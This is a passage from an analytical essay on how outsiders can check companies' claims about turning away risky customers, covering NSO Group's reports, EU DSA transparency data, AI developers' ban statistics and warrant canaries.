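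The remaining figures concern customers that NSO had accepted and later dropped. It had disconnected five since 2016 after investigating misuse. It also listed five with which it had "discontinued engagements" over human rights concerns, and estimated that the terminations had cost it more than $100 million in revenue. The two groups may overlap, so the total could be from five to ten customers. NSO did not explain how it had estimated the loss or how many years the estimate covered. It briefly described terminating one customer in 2020 after confirming that the customer had used Pegasus against a protected individual, but it did not identify the customer or the individual.

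That December, an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that NSO had cut off at least seven customers since 2019, with contracts worth a combined $80 million to $100 million a year, according to The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash to shift away* (2021). This gives NSO's claim some support, but the two accounts cover different periods, and NSO did not say whether its $100 million was an annual figure. NSO was also in talks with two American funds at the time, so anyone close to the company had reason to emphasise its break with bad customers.

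### Who approved the sales

NSO's Governance, Risk and Compliance Committee had the final say on high-risk sales. In June 2021 three of its five members were NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, its executive chairman, Asher Levy, and its general counsel, Shmuel Sunray. The other two, Stefan Kowski and Gunter Schmid, came from Novalpina Capital, which The Jerusalem Post described as NSO's main investor. NSO called Schmid, the committee's chair, an "Independent Advisor", but he was also a senior adviser to Novalpina. Every member therefore worked for a company that would lose money if the committee refused a sale.

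The five-member committee decided by simple majority. Most cases went first to a three-person management committee that included Hulio and Sunray, so when a risky sale moved up, two of the five members had already considered it. A committee like this can still refuse sales, and its members had reason to fear another scandal, but an outsider could not treat its approval as an independent check.

By the end of 2023 the members were Sunray; Yaron Shohat, the new chief executive; two other directors, Omri Lavie and Anthony Levy; and one independent director, Yuval Karniel. NSO had listed Karniel, a legal scholar, as an external adviser in 2021. Another adviser on that list, Timothy Dickinson of the law firm Paul Hastings, took NSO's next report to a meeting at the US House of Representatives in January 2024 on the company's behalf. Both men already had ties to NSO, though they may have given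 it frank advice in private.

### How the figures changed and then disappeared

In 2021 NSO Group promised to publish a report every year. The next one, *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), came out two and a half years later.

| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
| Countries ruled out | over 55 | 58 |
| New opportunities rejected | about 15% (Pegasus only, May 2020 to April 2021) | about 10% (since 2021) |
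| Value of rejected business | over $300 million "to date" | over $80 million a year |
| Customers cut off after investigations | 5 since 2016 | 6 |
| Revenue lost | over $100 million | $57 million |

Few of these rows allow a fair comparison. The rejection rate fell from 15% to 10%, but the two periods overlap by four months and NSO did not limit the later rate to Pegasus. NSO may have become less strict, or fewer risky governments may have applied. In 2021, NSO raised the minimum score a country needs on its human rights scale from 20 to 25 out of 100, which should have led to more rejections unless salespeople stopped submitting countries that were bound to fail.

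Even within the 2023 report, NSO was inconsistent about how it counted the customers it cut off. In one passage it wrote that reports received since January 2021 had led it to terminate six customers. In another it wrote that it had "suspended or terminated" six in the last two years. A suspended customer may get Pegasus back, so the second count may include customers who lost access only temporarily.

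NSO wrote that it rejected roughly 35% of submitted sales applications by value. If this covers the same opportunities as the 10% rate, the average rejected deal was nearly five times as large as the average deal it didn't reject. This may be to NSO's credit, if repressive governments wanted the most surveillance and NSO turned down its most lucrative prospects. But salespeople may also have put optimistic prices on deals that were never likely to close. An outsider would need the individual applications to tell which explanation is right.

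The cut-offs also count against NSO's vetting, because NSO had approved each of those customers. If it had 56 customers left after dropping six, it had cut off about one in ten over possible misuse. Some of the six may have signed up before NSO introduced its current procedure in 2020, so that rate is an imperfect measure of how well the procedure works.

NSO reportedly valued the business it rejected in 2024 at over $20 million. Its report published on 7 January 2026 omitted how many customers it had, how many it had turned away and how many it had dropped for abuse, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told The Record that NSO had offered no evidence of its enforcement, or even a list of countries it had left because of abuse. NSO did not respond to The Record's requests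 for comment.

NSO had strong reasons to care about its reputation at the time. The US government had put it on a trade blacklist in 2021 for supplying spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. Panagiotopoulos (2026) found in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that the company spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024 as part of a campaign to get off that list. By early 2026 it was moving to American ownership and had a new chairman, David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel. In the January report, NSO highlighted its part in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and Britain to limit the misuse of spyware. Officials from both countries told The Record that they had not invited NSO, which had sent a submission to a consultation open to anyone.

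NSO was free to stop publishing, which also makes the figures it had already published less informative. Suppose a company's refusal rate in any year is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%, and it publishes the rate only when it is at least 10%. The published rates will average 15%, although the true average is 10%. Even if every published rate is accurate, a reader who doesn't know about the missing years will overestimate the company's average rate by half. A reader in 2021 could not have known whether NSO would publish a bad figure, and so should have given less weight to a good one.

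NSO might have dropped the counts for a harmless reason, such as new owners wanting a different kind of report. But it can't claim that it has no such figures, because it collected them for years.

### What outsiders found

In July 2021, weeks after NSO's first report, a group of more than 80 journalists began publishing the Pegasus Project. They had a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected for surveillance in at least 10 countries, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. A number on the list does not prove anyone hacked the phone, but the journalists documented many misuses of Pegasus in countries including India, Mexico, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and found that someone had hacked it a few days after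 his death. NSO replied that its technology "was not used to listen, monitor, track or collect information" about Khashoggi or the relatives the journalists had named.

Much of this evidence concerns events before April 2020, when NSO adopted its current review procedure. Khashoggi died in 2018, and in 2019 Amnesty revealed that someone had used NSO's spyware against two Moroccan activists. These cases discredit NSO's earlier vetting, but they can't show whether the new procedure worked.

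Serbia is a better test. The Record reported that in February 2025 Amnesty found that someone had targeted two Serbian journalists with Pegasus, the third time in two years that it had documented Pegasus targeting of Serbian civil society. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, forensically confirmed another Pegasus infection in Serbia in September 2026. The customer responsible may have signed before 2020, but NSO says it repeats its due diligence on every customer at least once a year.

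Court records in the United States raise doubts about NSO's other statements. In 2021 it wrote that it did not operate Pegasus and had "no visibility into its usage". But legal documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit over an attack on about 1,400 devices indicated that NSO, not its government clients, ran the spyware, as Kirchgaessner (2024) reported for the Guardian in *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*. WhatsApp won damages of more than $167 million in May 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2025). Panagiotopoulos describes a later ruling that ordered NSO to pay $4 million and barred it from targeting WhatsApp's users. Although the case was not about refused customers, NSO's denial that it operated Pegasus appeared in the same report as its figures on refusals, and readers had to take both on trust.

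This evidence refutes the claim that NSO's vetting kept out abusive customers, but it doesn't test the claim that NSO refused some sales. An investigator can find Pegasus on a victim's phone and sometimes work out which government put it there, but a government that never got Pegasus leaves no such trace. NSO may have turned down $300 million of business while selling to other governments that went on to spy on journalists. Critics who treat the hacked phones as proof that NSO invented the refusals go beyond the evidence.

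NSO's main reply is that responsibility lies with its customers, who promise by contract to use Pegasus only against serious crime and terrorism. It says it investigates credible allegations and can shut down a customer's system remotely. In 2021 it said allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus in the previous three years. This rate counts only allegations, and people who never learn that their phone was hacked can't make one. The same problem affects NSO's claim in 2023 that a fall in reports of misuse showed its compliance programme was working.

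NSO also argues that the public hears about abuses but not about the attacks and kidnappings that Pegasus helped to stop, because its customers keep those secret. It says this secrecy also prevents it from naming customers or even telling victims what it found. But in a letter sent shortly before the 2021 report, Amnesty International (2021) argued that NSO and Novalpina had withheld information they could have published even under Israeli law. When the report came out, Amnesty said it read like a "sales brochure" and failed to disclose all the legal challenges NSO had faced over misuse.

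### Hacking Team's leaked customer list

Nobody outside NSO has been able to compare its policy with a full list of its customers. A leak made that comparison possible for Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold similar spyware. In its published customer policy, Hacking Team said it sold only to governments, reviewed buyers for human rights risks, and did not supply countries blacklisted by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations or NATO. Like NSO, it kept its customers' names secret.

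In July 2015 a hacker copied Hacking Team's internal files and put them online, including emails, invoices and a client list. The files showed that the company had sold its spyware to Sudan's intelligence service, although Sudan was under American sanctions and a European arms embargo. On one internal list, staff had marked only Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported".

In 2014, Citizen Lab named Sudan as a suspected user of Hacking Team's spyware after tracing the spyware's servers. When UN investigators then asked Hacking Team about Sudan, the company replied that it had no current business there. After the leak, it said it had cut Sudan off in 2014, so its reply may have been literally true, but by saying "current" it left out the earlier sale.

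The invoices settled the matter because Hacking Team had written them to collect money, not to persuade outsiders. An investigator could use them to find a customer the company had accepted but not disclosed. To find genuine refusals, the investigator would have had to search the emails for governments that asked to buy but never received an invoice.

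## What have transparency reports shown, and how have they been gamed?

A *transparency report* is a company's periodic public account of requests, enforcement or decisions, usually given as counts. Internet companies had been publishing them for more than a decade when NSO Group adopted the format. Anthropic now reports its account bans this way, so a series of public figures exists for at least one kind of declined deployment. The older reports show how useful such figures can be and how they go wrong.

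### From government requests to moderation decisions

Google published its first transparency report in 2010, counting how often governments had asked it for users' data or told it to remove content. Twitter and Microsoft followed. In June 2013 newspapers began printing documents, leaked by the US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, that described how the agency obtained data from large internet companies. Those companies wanted to show that government orders affected few of their users, and by the end of the year Facebook, Yahoo and Apple had published reports too.

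The police force or court that sent a government request can notice if a company has miscounted. Companies later began to report their own decisions to remove posts and suspend accounts. These are closer to declined deployments because only the company holds the full record. In 2018 a group of civil liberties organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms to publish counts of these decisions, give affected users the reason and let them appeal. The principles were voluntary, and each company still chose its own format.

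The European Union made reporting compulsory with the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. Platforms must publish regular totals. Whenever they restrict a user's content or account, they must also write a "statement of reasons" and send a copy without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission later prescribed a common template, and the largest platforms' first reports in that format were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026).

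### The same decisions, counted twice

Under the DSA, companies account for the same decisions in both a report and a database, so researchers can compare the two. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) did this for the eight largest social media platforms in *The DSA Transparency Database*, using all 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days. X (formerly Twitter) reported that software detected many violations and sometimes acted on them without a human, but it marked every decision in the database as manual. Facebook and Instagram also described heavy automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. TikTok's share of automated decisions differed by about 50 percentage points between the two sources.

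Some of the errors were probably innocent. Snapchat logged hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", a legal status that no organisation held at the time. Snapchat runs its own programme with the same name, and the researchers thought Snapchat had confused the two. The reports also covered earlier months than the database did, so a platform's practices could have changed in between.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) mostly compared the database with the law. It covered 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops and app stores. Only eight of the 33 fields that describe a decision were always mandatory, which left platforms a lot of discretion. Platforms attributed 99.8% of their decisions to breaches of their own terms and 0.2% to illegal content. Google Shopping supplied 52% of the entries, so the overall total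 is a poor measure of how Europe polices social media.

The common template allowed a more exact comparison. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million database entries for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the new reports. The table shows the decisions each platform made on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and its two columns should match.

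| Platform | In its report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

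YouTube reported about 176 times as many decisions as it entered in the database. Its two totals for advertisements agreed to within 2%, so the company was evidently able to produce matching counts. X sent the database only decisions about illegal content. It sent nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its typical entry arrived a month late, although its report was fuller and more consistent. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the report and the database entries.

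Platforms inflating their reports to look strict cannot explain every mismatch, because the reports sometimes show fewer decisions than the database. Snapchat entered 1.76 million decisions based on users' notices of illegal content in the database, but counted only 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues list errors, different readings of the rules and different counting methods as possible causes, and say that the data cannot show which source is right. The comparison also cannot reveal decisions that a platform left out of both sources, so a similar check on AI developers would miss most omitted acceptances.

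These platforms had a legal duty to report, a template and a regulator that can fine them, yet some of their totals still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A voluntary count of refused customers, in a format the developer designed, deserves less trust than these figures.

### How true figures can mislead

The discrepancies don't prove that any platform meant to deceive. But a company that did could get similar results without publishing a false number, and readers would have trouble telling the difference.

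One way to game a transparency report is to choose a flattering metric. Under the DSA template, platforms must report how well their automated moderation works, and YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92% for user content. It also had to report recall, the share of actual violations that the system catches, which was 0.15%. If both figures describe the same posts, then out of every million posts about 10,800 broke the rules and the system caught about 16 of them. A system that never flagged anything would also have been 98.92% accurate, because nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube may have calculated recall unusually, since it reported 99.96% for advertisements. Still, a company free to choose its metrics would publish the accuracy and leave out the recall. An AI developer could similarly report that it "correctly handled 99% of access requests" when nearly all of them came from harmless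 customers.

Companies have just as much leeway in choosing categories. When content breaks both the law and their own rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest count it under their own rules, so their reports show almost no illegal content removed on their own initiative. X said it had no such cases because it does not act on its own initiative "on the basis of illegality". Changing the unit can also obscure what happened. Until the end of 2025, Anthropic counted the "pieces of content" it reported to the US clearing house for child abuse material, but for early 2026 it counted "reports". One report can contain several pieces, so the rise from 5,005 to 15,079 differs from the real change by an unknown amount.

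A count looks more informative than it is when the denominator is left out. NSO did the reverse, giving a rejection rate without the number of applications. A count of bans also includes only the violations a developer detects, as *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) points out. The paper suggests checking a random sample of use to estimate the rest, as social media companies do for hate speech. Detection can have large gaps. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against bioweapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a separate document, and nobody could have inferred it from the number of banned accounts.

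Spam can also inflate enforcement totals, and a company that doesn't explain this could present a bot attack as a record year for enforcement. In 2019 Facebook reported that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in three months, nearly as many as it had monthly users. It had caught most of them within minutes of registration. Facebook warned that crude mass sign-ups drove the number and that the share of fake accounts among active users was a better guide.

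The choice of period matters too. NSO gave the value of its rejected business "to date" in one report and per year in the next. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers eight months of 2025, while the report described in OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers twelve. Longer periods can also hide a decline. Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third in the first half of 2025, but a single total for the twelve months to June 2025 would not have shown the drop.

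Finally, a company can stop publishing a series, as NSO did with its customer counts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, includes an example from AI. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it published none of the three. It still came third out of 13 companies, so a reader who looked only at the overall ranking would have missed the change.

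### What the checkers could see

Several outside checks on company reports have covered less than their names might suggest. The Global Network Initiative, which internet companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded in 2008, reviews how its member companies respond to government demands for data and censorship. Each company picks its assessor from a list of accredited firms. The assessor examines the company's policies and a selection of past cases, and the initiative's board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the initiative's principles. The review can expose a company that has no working procedure, but it doesn't certify the totals in the company's transparency report.

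Assessors also cannot examine what the law forbids a company to show them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from the initiative in October 2013 because secrecy orders had prevented member companies from telling it about US surveillance. A review of declined deployments would face the same obstacle if the customer were an intelligence agency.

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to check the figures in its enforcement report for Facebook and Instagram for the last quarter of 2021, and published EY's review in 2022. EY concluded that Meta had calculated its metrics fairly according to Meta's own stated criteria, and that its internal controls worked. EY had access to Meta's systems, so it could have caught invented removals and arithmetic errors. But because Meta set the criteria, a count of fake accounts can pass this kind of review even if nearly all of them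 were automated sign-ups that lasted a few minutes.

The DSA's yearly audits are compulsory and much broader. Each of the largest platforms must hire an independent auditor at its own expense, and the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on every obligation, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about every platform and search engine except Wikipedia, and that in 2025, 19 of the 21 published audits had a negative overall opinion. The exceptions were the adult site Stripchat, which received a positive opinion, and Snapchat, which received a positive opinion with comments.

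Those results look less damning when counted by obligation instead of by platform. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) found that 79% of the individual opinions in the 2025 round were positive and 6% were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The two counts differ because a single negative conclusion makes a platform's overall opinion negative. If an audit covered 50 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of failing, about 95% of platforms would fail overall. Platforms' press offices will therefore prefer to cite the count by obligation, while critics will prefer the count by platform.

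The auditors found weaknesses, and platforms did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what had been decided about their notice and how to challenge the decision. Compliance with this duty received a negative opinion in 43% of the reports. Notifying people matters for refusals too, since a person who receives a dated decision with reasons can later contradict a false report about it.

Critics of the audits object that companies choose their own auditors. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on matters that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) treats the switch as a way of avoiding FTI's recommendations and questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. Even after the switch, X's overall opinion in the 2025 round was negative,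 but other auditors could see that X had replaced the most critical firm.

The 2025 auditors finished before the new reports were due, so they could not have caught the mismatches in the table above. A later auditor with access to YouTube's internal records could find out whether the true number was nearer 30 million or 170,000, which researchers cannot do from the two public sources alone.

### Anthropic's eleven million bans

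No outside auditor has checked the figures on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page where the company reports its bans every six months. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
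| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic (2026) published the latest figures in July without explaining either increase. Several explanations fit the rise in bans:

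- Claude had many more users, and the share who broke the rules stayed the same.
- A larger share of users tried to misuse it.
- Anthropic got better at detecting abuse, or began banning people for behaviour that had previously earned a warning.
- A few operators created huge numbers of accounts automatically.
- Anthropic enforced its limits on countries and ownership more strictly.
- New identity checks exposed accounts that had escaped notice. Anthropic was introducing such checks by April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

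Anthropic also changed its description of what it bans people for. In August 2025, it mentioned only its Usage Policy, which sets out forbidden uses. By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The new description may cover more kinds of bans, or it may just describe the same ones more completely. The new wording first appeared with the figure of 1.45 million, so it can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million six months later.

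If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts had been bots whose operators never appealed, the other 1.4 million would have had to produce all 398,000 appeals. That is a rate of 28%, compared with 3% to 5% in earlier periods. So either bots make up a much smaller part of the increase, or their operators appeal about as often as everyone else. Some operators may do so, since an appeal is easy to automate.

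The higher success rate is the more worrying change. At the previous rate, about 13,000 of the 398,000 appeals would have succeeded instead of 42,000. There are several possible explanations. The most obvious is that Anthropic's bans became less accurate as it made more of them. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or one faulty detection rule may have caused a batch of wrongful bans that Anthropic then reversed. Or Anthropic may have cleared a backlog, in which case some of the overturned bans date from 2025. The page does not show whether each reversal belongs to an appeal from the same half-year.

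The published figures therefore leave the number of people Anthropic wrongly banned very uncertain. It is at least 42,000 if the reversals were correct, and would be about 1.2 million if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. It is probably well below 1.2 million, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

The main problem with using the total to measure declined deployments is that it treats all accounts alike. A spammer's throwaway account and a surveillance company's account each count as one ban. Anthropic does not separate businesses from individuals or give the reasons for the bans, so readers cannot tell how many resulted from its September 2025 bar on Chinese-owned firms. The total would also leave out any organisation that Anthropic turned away before it had an account.

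Anthropic could publish more without naming anyone. It split its child-safety reports for early 2026 into 12,614 found by matching known images, 2,018 found by a classifier for new ones, and 193 for other offences such as grooming. (These add up to 254 fewer than the total it gives.) Splitting its bans by policy and by type of customer would settle several of the questions above. Just the number of accounts banned when less than a day old would show how much of the ban total is spam.

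### What OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic's figures are thin, but on this subject it discloses more than its main rivals. Five indicators in the Transparency Index cover what a developer discloses about its acceptable use policy: who may use the model, for what, how the developer enforces the rules, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic all five points, Google four and OpenAI three. All 13 companies earned the points for describing permitted users and uses, so they differed only on enforcement and regional rules. Meta, which had paid EY to check its enforcement figures for Facebook and Instagram, earned only those two points, which means it did not adequately disclose how, or how often, it enforced the rules for its Llama 4 model.

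A company earns a point in the index for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is informative or true. Anthropic presumably earned its point for enforcement frequency by publishing its ban counts. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of declining interest. Seven companies submitted reports for the 2025 edition, compared with 14 the year before, and Microsoft was among those that refused.

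OpenAI reports every six months on government requests for user data, and its report under the EU's Digital Services Act gives figures on moderation in Europe. OpenAI also describes particular hacking and influence operations whose accounts it has banned. Unlike totals, these case studies contain details that other investigators can sometimes recognise. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, just as companies chose which vetoes to describe to Reuters in 2021.

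In 2024, Google made the unusually definite disclosure that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). This could mean that nobody broke the rules, that Google was not looking, or that it punished offenders under some other policy, such as the general terms of a Google account. The first is hard to believe of a company with so many users, especially one that reports millions of moderation decisions every month on YouTube.

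The DSA will not fill these gaps. Anthropic's report under the act covers only some features of Claude.ai, its service for the public, and the company notes that the template does not always suit such a product. The report would not include a ministry or defence contractor that negotiates a contract for Claude. The G7 countries' voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, has a wider scope. Participating organisations answer 39 open questions about how they manage risk. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some reports covered the whole company, and others focused partly on specific models. The paper found the answers hard to compare and recommended stronger verification.

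The Transparency Index comes closer to covering omitted acceptances, because two of its indicators cover a model's five largest business users and five largest government contracts. Of the seven indicators on a model's impact, which include these two, Anthropic and Google each satisfied two and OpenAI satisfied one. Full disclosure would still cover only the largest customers, and a small security agency with a few hundred accounts could do a great deal of harm without being among them.

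## Could a warrant canary work for risky customers?

A *warrant canary* is a regularly renewed statement that something has not happened. If the statement disappears, that suggests the thing has happened. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill first. Internet companies have published warrant canaries about secret government orders since 2006. An AI developer could similarly state that it has no surveillance customers. That statement would cover firms of every size, while a list of the developer's five largest business customers would miss a small surveillance firm.

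American companies publish canaries mainly because of national security letters, which the FBI can use to demand customer records without asking a judge first. These letters often come with a gag order that forbids the recipient to reveal that the letter exists. The FBI issued more than 15,000 of them about people in the United States in 2012 alone, according to Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*. A canary gets round the gag in four steps, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) set out in *What is a warrant canary?*:

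1. An internet provider states in its half-yearly report that it has received no national security letters. It is free to do so, because it has no secret to keep yet.
2. The FBI sends the provider a letter with a gag order.
3. The provider leaves the sentence out of its next report.
4. Readers notice the gap and infer that a letter has arrived.

Steven Schear suggested the idea in 2002 on the mailing list of the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy activists. Around the same time, the librarian Jessamyn West offered signs to libraries worried about the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the FBI's powers. Libraries could use one of the signs to tell visitors that the FBI had not been there. The signs relied on the premise that the law barred librarians from talking about an FBI visit only if one had happened, according to Scoop's *US Librarians Strike Back*.

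In 2006, the storage company rsync.net became the first business to publish a warrant canary. It promised a new message every week, with a cryptographic signature to show who had written it and recent headlines and sports scores to show that it was not old. The company warned that someone could still force it to sign a false message.

### Can a government compel a lie?

The legal argument for canaries is that a government may be able to order people to stay silent but not to lie. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to stop them. New Hampshire, for instance, could not require drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. In 2014 EFF knew of no court that had upheld an order to make a false statement, but it also knew of none that had upheld a warrant canary.

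Wexler argued that a court should apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, if the FBI tried to make a company keep a false canary. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason and no milder way to achieve the same end. It already lets some companies report national security requests in ranges such as 0–249, which looks like a milder way. But the government could reply that a company's switch from "none" to a range reveals its first request. Wexler also thought that if courts upheld the gag orders themselves under strict scrutiny, they would probably allow forced canaries too.

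Many practising lawyers are more doubtful. *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order* (Meyer, 2016) quotes Moxie Marlinspike, co-creator of the messaging app Signal, who wrote that every lawyer he had asked thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order outright. The security expert Bruce Schneier never believed warrant canaries would work. A judge can see what a company means by going silent. In *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, Schneier (2015) wrote that he could "easily imagine" a secret warrant that forbids the recipient to trigger its canary.

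EFF advised companies to ask a court for permission before they let a canary lapse. To allow time for that, it suggested publishing each report at least a few months after the period it covers. Following this advice reduces a company's legal risk, but its users get the warning months late.

Australia avoided the question by restricting true statements about warrants as well as false ones. Under a 2015 law, an agency needs a "journalist information warrant" before it can use telecoms data to identify a journalist's source. Anyone who discloses the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant can go to prison for two years, unless an exception applies. A newspaper therefore risks prosecution if it says it has never faced one.

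Schneier overstated the ban when he wrote that Australia had outlawed warrant canaries "entirely", because that offence concerns only one type of warrant. But the version of the act that the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) published in June applies nearly the same wording to many ordinary authorisations to obtain telecoms data. None of these offences would stop an AI developer from describing its customer contracts.

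### What happened to real canaries

The discussion site Reddit said in its January 2015 annual report that it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for user data. Its next report, in March 2016, omitted that statement. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that he had been advised "not to say anything one way or the other", according to Meyer.

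Most observers concluded that Reddit had received a request, but they could do little with the information. *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (Schneier, 2016) pointed out that a letter can affect one user or millions, and that nobody outside Reddit could tell how many this one affected or whether the company was fighting it. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* accepted that users had no reason to leave the site, but argued that the public would not have known to ask these questions without the canary.

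Pinterest's canary was the line "National security: 0" in its quarterly report. In 2015 the company switched to half-yearly reports and changed the figure to "0-249". US law allows companies that have received national security requests to report them in ranges like this. A company with no requests could have kept writing "0", so EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received at least one.

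Outsiders rarely find out whether such an inference was right, but they did in the case of Riseup, a collective that provides email to activists. Riseup failed to renew its canary on time in late 2016. At first nobody could be sure that it was late, because its ten earlier updates had come at irregular intervals, from just over two months to more than four, as The Intercept's *Something Happened to Activist Email Provider Riseup, but It Hasn't Been Compromised* noted. In February 2017 Riseup (2017) revealed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one concerning the contact address of an extortion ring and the other an account that someone was using for ransomware.

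The canary had worked, but Riseup regretted its wording. The statement was so broad that a minor criminal investigation triggered the canary just as a raid on its servers would have, and users panicked. Riseup then limited the canary to events that could endanger users' security, and removed any mention of gag orders or national security letters. The change was reasonable, but Riseup could now receive another gagged warrant without users seeing any difference in the canary.

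SpiderOak, a backup service, set off what was probably a false alarm in August 2018. Three employees in different parts of the world had to sign its canary, using keys kept on offline computers. The company found this slow, according to a statement that PiunikaWeb quoted, and announced that a transparency report would replace the canary. Boing Boing (2018) wrote that the canary had "worked exactly as it was supposed to", by which it meant that SpiderOak had received a secret order.

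Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, wrote that SpiderOak had either received a national security letter or did not understand how canaries work, and that "No one knows" which. An employee replied on his blog that SpiderOak had received no letter, warrant or subpoena and that the canary was still online, but a company hiding an order might say the same. The *Transparency Report* that replaced the canary gives users less information. SpiderOak says in it that it might be unable to tell users about a secret subpoena, so a count of zero does not rule one out.

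In 2014, a sentence about Patriot Act orders disappeared from Apple's transparency report, causing a similar scare. Wexler thought the sentence had probably disappeared because the report's format changed.

EFF and four partner organisations saw many more such cases through Canary Watch, a website that tracked canaries from early 2015 until May 2016. It began with 11 canaries and ended with almost 70, nearly all in different formats. Some companies renewed theirs daily and others yearly. Many canaries were days or weeks late, and some companies never renewed theirs. Other companies changed a few words, or moved the statement to a new address without warning. Some canaries vanished and later came back unchanged, and some disappeared along with the websites that hosted them. EFF concluded that readers could only speculate about what a missing canary meant.

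Real warnings are hard to recognise if companies often forget to renew their canaries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of companies with canaries receive a secret order in a given year and all of them let the canary lapse, while 20% of the others miss a renewal by accident. Out of 1,000 companies, 50 canaries would lapse because of an order and 190 by accident, so only about 21% of the missing canaries would indicate a secret order. If only 1% of the others missed a renewal, the figure would be 84%. A company can therefore make its canary much more informative by renewing it on time.

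### Cloudflare's canary about its own decisions

Most canaries concern what a government has done to a company, but Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, published one about its own treatment of customers. It stated that it had never terminated a customer or taken down content "due to political pressure". An AI developer would promise almost the reverse, that it had turned risky customers away.

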